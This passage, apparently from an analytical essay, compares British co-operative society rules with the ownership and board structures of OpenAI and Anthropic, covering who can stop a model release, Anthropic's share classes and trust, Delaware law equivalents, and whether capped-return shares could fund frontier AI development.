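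Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. There appears to have been no appeal ruling by early December 2026, so the recapitalisation stands. In Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026), one academic interviewed thought Musk's underlying question had merit even if he was not the ideal person to raise it.

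### OpenAI's cap and a society's limit

Ruth, the investor in the rural broadband society, would need 1,980 years of interest to reach a cap of 100 times her investment. A society's limit restricts what an ordinary member earns in every good year, whereas OpenAI's first investors could have become extremely rich without reaching their cap.

The two limits also differ in how they can be removed. OpenAI's was set by a private contract, so the parties could agree to replace it, and the investors among them stood to gain from doing so. The public, which was meant to benefit from the excess returns, was not a party to the contract and depended on the nonprofit's board and the attorneys general to protect its interests.

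A society that offered shares with unlimited returns would risk losing its registration, even if every investor agreed, so it would normally have to become a company first.

Registration would not have made OpenAI's cap permanent, because a few large investors, if they were the only members, could easily have voted to convert. Even the statutory asset lock would probably not have stopped the nonprofit from exchanging its claim on future profits for shares of equal value. The regulator would have had to decide whether a 26 per cent stake and a warrant were worth as much as all returns above the caps.

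## Who can overrule investors at OpenAI and Anthropic, and which society rules could be added

OpenAI removed its cap on returns in October 2025 but kept its other restraint on investors, the nonprofit's control of the board. Anthropic has never capped returns, so it relies only on control of the board. Both companies resemble a British society in that investors can own most of the business without choosing most of its directors. But a society's members, who may number in the thousands, make that choice, while at OpenAI and Anthropic a handful of people do.

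### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, the company in which investors hold shares, and can remove any of them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this right in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. Investors cannot gain the right by buying more shares.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone designated in his place decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

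OpenAI's directors balance shareholders' interests against the mission on most questions. On safety and security, however, OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware's attorney general require them to consider only the mission. They could not justify releasing a model on the ground that a delay would cost six months of sales.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which makes it harder for them to act as a check on the company. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI promised Delaware that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not be directors of the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is not a company director. Neither is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026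 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

The undertakings matter because the attorneys general can enforce them and investors cannot waive them. But the attorneys general could agree to change them. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes.

### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

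Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. It announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), about $93.5 billion in total. Anthropic had told them in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

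Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for the share sale, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
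| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote normally decides the other three. New share sales cannot dilute that percentage. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company but still 50.1 per cent of the vote.

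If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. Investors could therefore decide an issue that divides the founders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so investors could not replace all the directors at one meeting.

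If the dangerous model belonged to Anthropic, the trust would have to act through the directors it appoints. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the board and replace four directors. The board has a safety and risk committee, but Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

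The trust's majority also depends on filling all four of its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, reports that one was vacant in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the five trustees as financially disinterested. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

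### Who can remove the trust

The trust's share has no expiry date, but others can take away its power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's legal advisers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original rules. The trustees and stockholders could amend the arrangements together, or a supermajority of stockholders could do so alone. The advisers called the second route "a kind of failsafe" for investors. The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

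Outsiders could not check how this worked, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from that agreement. A few days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

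The share sale seems to have changed who could use the failsafe. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Public investors cannot win a general shareholder vote against the founders, so they could hardly remove the trust without the founders' support. This protects the trust from outside funds but not from insiders with a great deal of money at stake. At $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, or $4 billion after the promised gifts. A rule meant to last should not depend on the founders' continued support for the trust, even though they created it and may never want to remove it.

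### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman against the wishes of investors and staff, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote on the decision, and Microsoft, the largest of them, had no seat on the board.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered them jobs. A planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion was also at risk. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

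The directors gave way and reversed the dismissal, without a court order or a shareholder vote, because OpenAI could achieve very little without its staff and they would have had no control over a rival laboratory inside Microsoft. Weiss says more generally that even people who want only what is best for the public may yield to investors or partners if the company would otherwise fail.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, believe that the directors acted at least partly to protect the safety mission. Either way, the board removed a popular chief executive without giving staff a specific reason. Employees might react differently if directors delayed one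 model and showed them an alarming test result.

Giving each member one vote would not have helped the board, since employees can leave a society as easily as a company. Keeping shares at par might have helped a little, because employees whose shares could never be worth more than they paid would have lost nothing from a cancelled share sale. They might still have followed Altman out of loyalty or to protect their jobs.

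### Pressure from staff and suppliers

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies gradually give up their social commitments. Suppose a bidder plans to save money by making a clean company pollute, so it can offer shareholders a higher price. A shareholder with 100 shares out of a billion may dislike pollution, but her decision will almost certainly not affect the result, so she takes the money. Directors who foresee such a bid may have the company start polluting anyway to keep the share price up.

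One member, one vote prevents this kind of takeover in a society, as the founders' share does at Anthropic. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that AI companies have protected themselves against the wrong people. It calls staff and suppliers who own equity "superstakeholders". They gain from a higher share price, as investors do, but the company also needs their skills or computing power every day. On this view, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft had more influence in November 2023 than any ordinary shareholder could have had.

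Anthropic's new structure may strengthen this objection, because employees now share the power to overrule the trust. The best reply is that employees want more than money. Fried and Reiter note that some of OpenAI's apparently most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. A company that neglects safety can therefore lose scarce staff too. How much this helps depends on which employees are hardest to replace, which voting rules can't determine.

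### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter make a nearly opposite criticism. They call the people who control OpenAI and Anthropic "self-appointed mission guardians", who decide how much profit investors must give up even though nobody chose them to represent the public. These guardians may do too little, but they may also do too much and harm both the investors and their own mission.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors. The directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

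In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. The announcement led to boycotts and lawsuits, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever responded by giving the licensee everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream indefinitely, which the directors had tried to prevent.

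Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, and think the investors' failsafe may explain why Anthropic had avoided it. They admit that the failsafe also makes the trust less able to protect the public. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

Three companies are a small sample, and Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked tolerably for 20 years. Its directors lost partly because Unilever controlled the contracts, which left them with too little power. OpenAI's guardians answer to state attorneys general, who supervise its nonprofit parent and hold its formal commitments.

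The criticism fits Anthropic's trust better. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the company and certain large, long-standing groups of stockholders could sue the trustees under the original agreement. They might sue trustees for harming the business, but probably not for letting it release a profitable but unsafe model.

A society avoids part of this problem because members can vote out the board. But an AI developer that serves "humanity" cannot enrol everyone. Its founders would still have to decide who could join, and those members would speak for people who had not chosen them.

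### What guardians know

Weiss adds that honest independent directors can still make poor decisions because they know less than the founders about the technology and its risks. The Co-operative Bank's former chairman, who badly misstated its assets, is an extreme case.

Better information can reduce this disadvantage. OpenAI's undertakings let Kolter attend the company's board meetings, although he is not one of its directors. According to loops, Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify the trust before certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Both arrangements give outsiders a chance to ask questions before it is too late, though neither gives them the same knowledge as the people who trained the model.

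Competition limits what even well-informed guardians can achieve. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to take the profitable opportunities that guarded companies refuse. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not unilaterally slow development of the most capable models. The society rules below could protect a board that wanted to wait, but they would not restrain its rivals.

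### Capped, redeemable stock in Delaware

A Delaware company can copy a society's shares quite closely. The state's General Corporation Law lets a company issue stock that it can redeem when it chooses, when the holder asks, or when a specified event occurs. The charter can fix the dividend and the redemption price. An AI developer could sell shares for $1,000, pay at most 5 per cent a year without making up missed payments later, and buy the shares back for $1,000. Much preferred stock already works similarly.

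As in a society, the holder could not count on getting her money back on request. A Delaware company must not redeem shares if that would impair its capital, and must always leave some voting stock outstanding. In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to make ThoughtWorks, a software company, pay investors the full redemption price of their preferred stock, because the company lacked the funds.

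The main difference is that a society can hold leftover profit in reserve indefinitely without any member owning it, while in a Delaware company the remaining value belongs to the common stockholders. If the founders held the common stock, a cap on outside investors' returns would enrich the founders. To prevent this, a charity would have to hold the common stock, much as OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to everything above the caps.

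Normally the directors propose a change to the charter and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it. The law also gives a class of stock its own vote on changes that damage its special rights, but Delaware courts interpret this protection narrowly. A charity might have no separate vote on raising the investors' dividend, even though the increase would leave less for the charity. The charter should therefore explicitly require the charity's consent. The charity could still bargain its rights away, as OpenAI's did in 2025, so someone would have to supervise it too.

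### Votes per person, or with a ceiling

Delaware law gives each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. The leading case on how far a charter can depart from this is *Providence and Worcester Co. v. Baker*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1977.

The company's shareholders had one vote for each of their first 50 shares and one more for every 20 shares above that. Nobody could vote more than a quarter of all the shares, except as a proxy for others. For a holder of more than 50 shares:

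votes = 50 + (shares − 50) ÷ 20

A holder of 50 shares had 50 votes, while a holder of 100,000 shares had only about 5,047. The trustees of the Penn Central railroad held about 28 per cent of the stock but could cast only about 3 per cent of the votes. They argued that Delaware law did not allow shares of the same class to carry different voting rights.

A lower court agreed with them, but the Supreme Court upheld the scheme. It reasoned that the shares were identical and that the charter's voting limits applied to the person who held them. If a large shareholder sold 50 shares to a newcomer, the newcomer would have 50 votes. In 2023 the Court of Chancery relied on the decision in a case about Bumble, the dating app company, whose charter gave certain shareholders ten votes a share and everyone else one.

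A charter giving each shareholder one vote would probably be valid for the same reason, though the 1977 case involved a sliding scale and a ceiling. The rule would be harder to enforce than in a society, whose board can refuse new members. A fund could divide its shares among 20 companies and claim 20 votes. Brokers hold most listed shares for their customers, so the company may not know who the owners are. The charter would have to count related holders as one person and let the company demand proof of ownership.

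Listing also makes a voting ceiling harder to add, because Nasdaq does not let a listed company reduce the votes of its existing public shareholders and gives capped voting plans as an example of what it forbids. Anthropic could have adopted a ceiling before its share sale but probably cannot impose one on its Class A holders now. A ceiling would change little while the founders' share exists, but it would matter after the founders are gone, when a few large funds might otherwise choose the directors whom the trust does not appoint.

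The voting stockholders could normally repeal the voting ceiling by amending the charter. But the ceiling would also apply to the vote on that amendment, so a large investor could not use all its shares to remove it.

### A locked charter clause

A Delaware charter can require more than a majority for any decision, and repealing that requirement takes the same higher vote. If the charter requires 90 per cent support to raise the cap on returns, stockholders also need 90 per cent to change the 90 per cent requirement itself. Delaware law offers stronger protection on this point than British law, which gives societies no express power of this kind.

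A high voting threshold offers little protection when everyone who votes would benefit from repeal. A clause forbidding all amendments might well be invalid, because the law gives companies a general power to amend their charters.

A better lock would give one share to an independent body and require that body's consent. This "golden share" would not need to carry any right to profits or any other votes. Anthropic's Class T share shows that investors will accept something similar, though its main purpose is to elect directors.

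A lock on an AI developer's charter would need to cover amendment "by merger, consolidation or otherwise", as well as conversion to another legal form, a move to another state, dissolution and the sale of the business. Delaware treats a merger as a separate transaction from a charter amendment, even when the merger replaces the charter. In 2002 the Court of Chancery let Juniper use a merger to remove protections that its preferred stockholders thought they had, because the charter did not clearly cover mergers. Since 2020 a Delaware company has also been able to give up its public benefit corporation status by an ordinary majority, unless its charter requires more.

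### An outside registrar

Delaware's company registry checks that a charter is in order and files it. It does not check whether a public benefit corporation is still pursuing its purpose, and it will not strike one off for paying investors too much. A company that wanted supervision like the FCA's would have to arrange it itself.

OpenAI has come closest, because the attorneys general can act against its nonprofit parent. Another developer could place itself under a charity and offer the state similar undertakings. Or it could give a golden share to a university or scientific academy, which would have to inspect the accounts each year and could sue if the company broke its limits. A private certificate would be weaker, because the certifying body could only withdraw its label.

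Delaware law also lets some shareholders enforce the public purpose. Investors in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over the directors' duty to balance interests if together they own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough, so a safety campaign with a rich supporter could bring a case. It would have trouble winning, because courts defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest.

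The four rules differ most in who could undo them:

| Society rule | Nearest Delaware version | Who could repeal it |
|---|---|---|
| Par-value shares with limited interest | Redeemable stock with a fixed maximum dividend, and a charity holding the common stock | Directors and a majority of the voting stock, plus the charity if the charter requires its consent |
| One member, one vote | A vote per person, or a ceiling on each holder's votes | Directors and stockholders, voting under the ceiling |
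| Asset lock | A charter clause that only an independent shareholder can release | Directors and stockholders, with that shareholder's consent |
| FCA registration | Undertakings to an attorney general, or a golden share with powers of inspection | The company and the attorney general, or the company and the holder of the share |

In every row, the people who adopted the rule, or the bodies they appointed, can eventually agree to remove it. The statutory asset lock is firmer because a society's members can never remove it. A Delaware company could get closest by choosing an independent shareholder that gains nothing from repeal and is forbidden by its own constitution to consent to it.

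### Becoming a British society

An AI developer could also use the British rules directly by becoming a society. Companies regularly do this under section 115 of the 2014 Act. They must pass a special resolution, which needs 75 per cent of the votes cast, and the FCA must then be satisfied that the new body qualifies as a co-operative or benefits the community.

If the nominal value of a member's shares, the figure printed on them, is above the Act's £100,000 limit, the company can turn the excess into loan stock. The price is the difficulty for a valuable company, because the Act uses the shares' nominal value rather than their market value.

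Suppose a British AI company has a million £1 shares, now worth £500 each, and a fund owns 200,000 of them, a stake worth £100 million. After the company converts to a society, the fund might have £100,000 in society shares and £100,000 in loan stock, with no claim to the rest. Investors would be unlikely to vote for that unless the company first bought them out or issued them loan stock worth close to the full value of their shares. Loans that large could take the society decades to repay.

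Section 115 applies only to companies registered under British company law, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not use it. Either could set up a society in Britain to buy its American company, but that company's shareholders would expect the market price. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion.

Registration is much more practical for a new developer, because no one would lose existing gains. Its founders could register a community benefit society, adopt the asset lock and invite investors to join on those terms. The FCA would check the society's purpose and what it paid for capital. The FCA would not judge whether a model was safe to release, and nothing in the Act requires a society to be cautious.

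### Ways round the rules

A limit on a society's shares does not automatically apply to the companies it owns. The Co-operative Group kept one member, one vote while hedge funds took a majority stake in its bank. An AI society could likewise put its models into a subsidiary and sell uncapped shares in it. To prevent this, the society's rules would have to restrict the sale of a subsidiary's shares as strictly as a conversion of the society itself.

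Licences can transfer control without a sale of shares, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's found. If a developer gives a cloud company the right to run its models and offer them to customers, the developer's safety committee may be unable to stop the cloud company from releasing them. Anthropic must notify its trust before transferring a capable model, which allows the trustees to object or replace directors, but this is weaker than a veto. A contract that lets the developer suspend the licence for safety reasons would help more.

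Delaware requires a stockholder vote when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, but this rule suits factories better than software. A trained model is a set of files, so a developer can sell a copy, keep the original, and may appear to have sold very little. A locked charter should name the models and require consent before anyone outside the company receives a copy. This would not stop a rival from hiring the staff, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023.

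Lenders and suppliers can also use contracts to impose demands that shareholders can no longer impose by voting. A loan might let a bank demand immediate repayment if revenue falls below a certain level, which would make it dangerous for the company to delay a release for long. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic will have to keep growing to pay for them, whoever elects its directors. A charter could require the trust's consent to contracts of this size, but the trustees would need enough expert staff to judge them before the company signed.

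## Whether capped shares could pay for frontier AI

A Delaware company could copy most of a society's rules, but it would still have to find people willing to buy shares on those terms. British societies have found such buyers for village pubs and wind turbines. A frontier AI developer needs thousands of times as much money, but the harder problem is that its early backers run a much greater risk of losing everything they invest.

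### What societies raise

A community share offer, in which a society sells withdrawable shares to the public, typically raises a few hundred thousand pounds. Ethical Consumer's *Community share offers thrive*, which summarises a national review published in 2020, reports that 104,203 people had invested £155 million in more than 440 local services and spaces since 2012. That is about £1,500 a person and £350,000 a project. Scottish figures are similar. NEN's *New report demonstrates community wealth building in action* reports that a Scottish support programme has helped with 70 share offers in ten years, and that the organisations involved raised £21.8 million from 21,468 investors.

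Even these sums seldom come from members alone. *A record year for the Community Shares Booster Fund in 2025* (Dawson, 2026) describes how a society in Hull saved the New Clarence pub. Local people bought £85,000 of shares, and the society gained 440 members. A fund run by Co-operatives UK and a partner added £75,000 in matching shares and a £10,000 grant to prepare the share offer, and the government gave £250,000. Local people supplied about a fifth of the £420,000 total. Power to Change (2020), a trust that supports community businesses, found in the national review that every £1 from an individual came with at least £1.18 in grants, loans and institutional investment.

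Large societies rely on members' shares even less. In recent years the Co-operative Group has had around £70 million of members' share capital, against total equity of more than £2 billion, which is mostly retained profit. It also borrows from banks and bondholders. Housing associations, which hold most of the sector's assets, have paid for their homes mainly with government grants, loans and rents. A member often holds a single £1 share that pays no interest. English associations together owe lenders roughly £100 billion.

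The £223 billion of assets on the societies' register is poor evidence that capped shares can raise large sums. It shows that an organisation without profit-seeking shareholders can borrow heavily once it has a dependable income. The Co-operative Group built up its reserves over more than a century of selling groceries, but a new AI developer has no such reserves and cannot wait that long to build them.

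### What OpenAI and Anthropic need

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 came to $119.5 billion. Public investors paid $93.5 billion of this, and seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, paid the other $26 billion on the same terms. About $1.9 billion of the total went to existing shareholders who were selling. Six months earlier, the company had raised $65 billion privately.

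Most of this money will go on computing power. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven contracts worth $630 billion in Anthropic's filing. The company cannot cancel about 70 per cent of that, or $441 billion, even if it never uses the capacity. Mowshowitz's rougher total of $800 billion may include other commitments. For comparison, the Apollo programme cost about $26 billion at the time, or roughly $260 billion in 2020 money.

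OpenAI loses more, with an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, up from $8.8 billion the year before, according to RTTNews. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore 2026) puts the loss for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $10.9 billion, although revenue had grown by about half since the second quarter. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years, though that figure may have changed since.

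Investor demand for OpenAI's uncapped shares has also been limited. In early November, Reuters reported the first part of a new round in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A month later, OpenAI had extended the $20 billion round because it had not yet filled it, according to a Financial Times report cited in Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026).

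On 2 December 2026 the pound stood just above $1.30, according to Currency News UK's *Pound Sterling to Dollar Forecast* (2026). At that rate OpenAI's third-quarter loss was about £8.4 billion:

£8.4 billion ÷ £100,000 = 84,000 people

To cover OpenAI's loss for one quarter, 84,000 individuals would each have to buy the most withdrawable shares the law allows, and another 84,000 would be needed the next quarter if the loss stayed the same. If each person invested £1,500, as an ordinary community investor does, OpenAI would need 5.6 million people a quarter. The whole £155 million in the national review would have covered less than two days of the loss.

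An operating loss overstates the cash a company needs, because it includes non-cash costs such as shares given to staff. In the first quarter of 2026 OpenAI reported an operating loss of $9.3 billion but used only $3.7 billion in cash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Covering that cash would have taken about 28,000 maximum holdings. That is more manageable, but it would still require 28,000 people who could each spare £100,000 for an investment that might never pay them back. OpenAI also had more than $73 billion in cash and securities, so it did not need to raise new money every quarter.

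### Why the £100,000 limit is not decisive

The statutory limit need not stop a society from raising sums like these, because it does not apply to shares that the society never has to repay (non-withdrawable shares) or to shares held by another registered society. A pension fund, for example, could lawfully buy £1 billion of non-withdrawable shares.

The fund could also have different terms from everyone else. The Law Commission finds nothing in the Act to stop a society from issuing classes of share with different rates of return. The registrar has accepted shares for non-user investors since 2006, after European law recognised them. A co-operative developer might pay its users 3 per cent and an outside fund 12 per cent, if the FCA was satisfied that the users remained in control.

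Other societies could not supply much of the money, even though the law does not cap their shareholdings. FCA figures put the combined assets of all societies except housing associations at about £25 billion, and much of that is shops, stock and equipment. OpenAI's operating losses in the first three quarters of 2026 were roughly £23 billion.

A large fund would also worry that the members could change its terms after it had invested. Suppose a society promises outside investors a return of up to 12 per cent, and its users later vote to cut this to 4 per cent. In a company, holders of three quarters of the affected shares would normally have to agree, and holders of 15 per cent could ask a court to cancel the change. The Act gives a society's investors no equivalent protection, so they depend on the society's rules. The Law Commission proposes to require consent from 75 per cent of the holders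 affected. A society that wants money from a large fund could already include this requirement in its rules.

The FCA also treats it as a warning sign if a society "seeks to attract capital mainly by focusing on potential return on investment". The standard is stricter for a charitable society, where the interest must not in itself be a reason to buy the shares. Venture fund managers, however, owe it to their investors to invest for the return.

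### The return that a risky venture must offer

An investor who might lose everything needs a large gain if the venture succeeds. The size of that gain depends on the yearly return she could expect elsewhere (r), the number of years she must wait (t), and the venture's chance of success (p).

If she invested £1 elsewhere at r, she would expect to have (1 + r)^t after t years. Suppose that the venture pays her m times her money if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. On average she gets p × m. She is no worse off than she would have been elsewhere when the two are equal:

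p × m = (1 + r)^t

so that

m = (1 + r)^t ÷ p

Suppose a new AI developer has a 5 per cent chance of success, and an investor wants a return of 10 per cent a year and will wait seven years. UK Private Capital (2026), the industry's trade body, reports that investors who sold UK holdings in 2025 had kept them for almost seven years on average. At 10 per cent a year, £1 grows to £1.95 in seven years. If the investor gets nothing back when the developer fails, success must return about 39 times the investment (1.95 divided by 0.05).

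If a fund puts £1 million into each of a hundred such developers and 95 fail, the other five must return £39 million each, or £195 million in total, for the fund to earn 10 per cent a year over seven years. Spreading the money makes the result more predictable, but the gains from the few successes still have to cover the losses on the rest.

| Chance of success | Multiple needed after seven years | Equivalent yearly return if it succeeds |
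|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 12% |
| 50% | 3.9 | 21% |
| 20% | 9.7 | 38% |
| 5% | 39 | 69% |
| 2% | 97 | 92% |

A member's £1,000 in a society paying 5 per cent a year would grow to about £1,407 over the same seven years if she reinvested the interest. With a 5 per cent chance of receiving that sum and a 95 per cent chance of receiving nothing, she can expect about £70 on average, so the other £930 is in effect a donation.

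Society members do care about more than money, which is the usual reply, but their goodwill lowers only r, the return they require. Even an investor who sets r at zero, wanting only her money back on average, needs 20 times her investment from a success if the chance of success is 5 per cent. To accept society interest on a venture like this, she would have to be willing to lose most of her money on average, as OpenAI's first donors in 2015 were.

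Community businesses avoid the problem because few of them fail. Power to Change found that 92 per cent of those that had sold community shares were still trading, whereas only 42 per cent of new companies survive for five years. An investor who puts £1,000 into a business with a 92 per cent chance of repaying her, and who wants 3 per cent a year for five years, needs £1,260 if it succeeds. The terms societies offer come close to this, since 5 per cent simple interest would give her £1,250. The 92 per cent figure may overstate her chance of being repaid, because some of the businesses were less than five years old and a business can keep trading without repaying its members. Grants also absorb some of the risk that shareholders would otherwise bear.

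This makes OpenAI's old caps look much less arbitrary. With a cap of 100 times, an investor who wanted an expected return of 10 per cent a year over seven years would have needed OpenAI to have about a 2 per cent chance of reaching the cap. Microsoft's projected maximum of about seven times its total investment would have required a 28 per cent chance. It makes sense to lower caps as a developer becomes a safer investment, and OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to lower its caps for that reason.

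The formula leaves out partial success and any extra return investors may demand for bearing risk or for being unable to sell. Nobody knows p, and founders and investors usually disagree about it. p is much higher for Anthropic today than for a new developer. Tully reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. But even if success were certain, 5 per cent would not be enough for an investor who could earn 10 per cent elsewhere at similar risk.

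### When the lowest necessary rate is enormous

British regulators have long asked whether a society pays more for capital than it needs to. In 1939 the registry required that interest not exceed the rate "necessary to obtain and retain the capital" for the society's objects. This test keeps rates low for a shop that can borrow from a bank. But a developer with a 5 per cent chance of success could honestly say it had to offer 39 times the investment.

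The Law Commission's proposed second test, that interest must also be reasonable, would not help such a developer much. The test would add nothing to the first if a registrar treated 69 per cent a year as reasonable because investors demanded it. If the registrar instead compared the rate with the rate on a commercial loan, as the Commission suggests, the society would not raise the money.

Payment timing would also be a problem. A developer may lose money for years and then earn a great deal, but the FCA's interest tests discourage a society from paying more interest later to make up for years when it paid little. A society that paid nothing for six years would have to declare interest of about 3,800 per cent for the seventh to reach a multiple of 39. A co-operative could instead use shares for non-user investors, because the tests do not apply to those shares. It could not get the same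 result by calling the investment a loan, because the FCA objects to loans that a society uses to distribute profits.

### Selling capped capital to institutions

Nationwide, the largest building society, has sold capped shares to institutions. After the financial crisis it needed more capital that could absorb losses, and in December 2013 it sold £550 million of "core capital deferred shares" at £100 each. Nationwide never has to repay them. Each holder has one vote, however many shares they own. The yearly payment was initially capped at £15 a share, and the cap rises with inflation. Nationwide has normally paid £10.25 a share, or about 10 per cent of the original price.

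This is good evidence that professional investors will accept a cap and a single vote together. But Nationwide was a profitable lender with millions of customers, and its investors had little reason to fear losing everything. They could also sell their shares on the London Stock Exchange. When Nationwide issued more in 2017, buyers paid about £160 a share, so an original investor could have gained roughly 60 per cent on top of the yearly payments. Ruth's shares in the broadband society, by contrast, stay at par. Nationwide's two issues raised around £1.4 billion in total, which would cover about two weeks of OpenAI's recent losses.

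Parliament tried to open a similar route for other mutuals with the Mutuals' Deferred Shares Act 2015, which allows the Treasury to let friendly societies and mutual insurers issue deferred shares, with restrictions on the holders' votes. The Treasury appears never to have made the necessary regulations, so investors have never had a chance to price such shares. The 2015 Act would not have helped an AI developer registered under the 2014 Act in any case.

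The government capped dividends from community interest companies, but investors found the cap too low and it was later removed. From 2005, the yearly dividend on each share could be no more than 5 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. With base rate at 4.5 per cent, a £10,000 investment could earn at most £950 a year. The government raised the limit to 20 per cent in 2010, or £2,000 on the same investment, and abolished it in 2014. It kept the rule limiting total dividends to 35 per cent of profits.

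A limit of this second kind suits risky ventures better, because the permitted return grows with success. If investors put £100 million into a community interest company and needed £3.9 billion back, the company could pay that in dividends after making about £11 billion in distributable profits. The other 65 per cent of those profits would stay in the business or go to its community purpose. But investors would gain from every extra pound of profit, with no fixed ceiling, so this limit does much less to weaken their interest in growth.

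Anthropic's sale suggests that investors care much less about votes than about gains. The seven technology companies bought Class N shares, which normally have no votes, at the same $83 that the public paid for shares with votes. Both classes have the same rights to profits under Anthropic's filing. The comparison is imperfect because the founders' majority makes a public investor's vote nearly worthless, and a chip supplier has other ways to influence a customer. But both groups could expect to share fully in any rise in the price. By 1 December the shares were trading above $110, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), a gain of about a third in less than two weeks that holders of par-value shares would not have received.

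Capped shares might still work for a developer that is already profitable. If Anthropic had raised its $119.5 billion on Nationwide's terms, annual payments to investors at 10.25 per cent would have come to about $12 billion. Its operations generated cash at a rate of about $8 billion a year in the first half of 2026. If its growth continued, it might soon be able to afford the payments, and it could skip them in a bad year. But investors might not have bought capped shares when they could buy uncapped ones with the same money.

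### Borrowing instead

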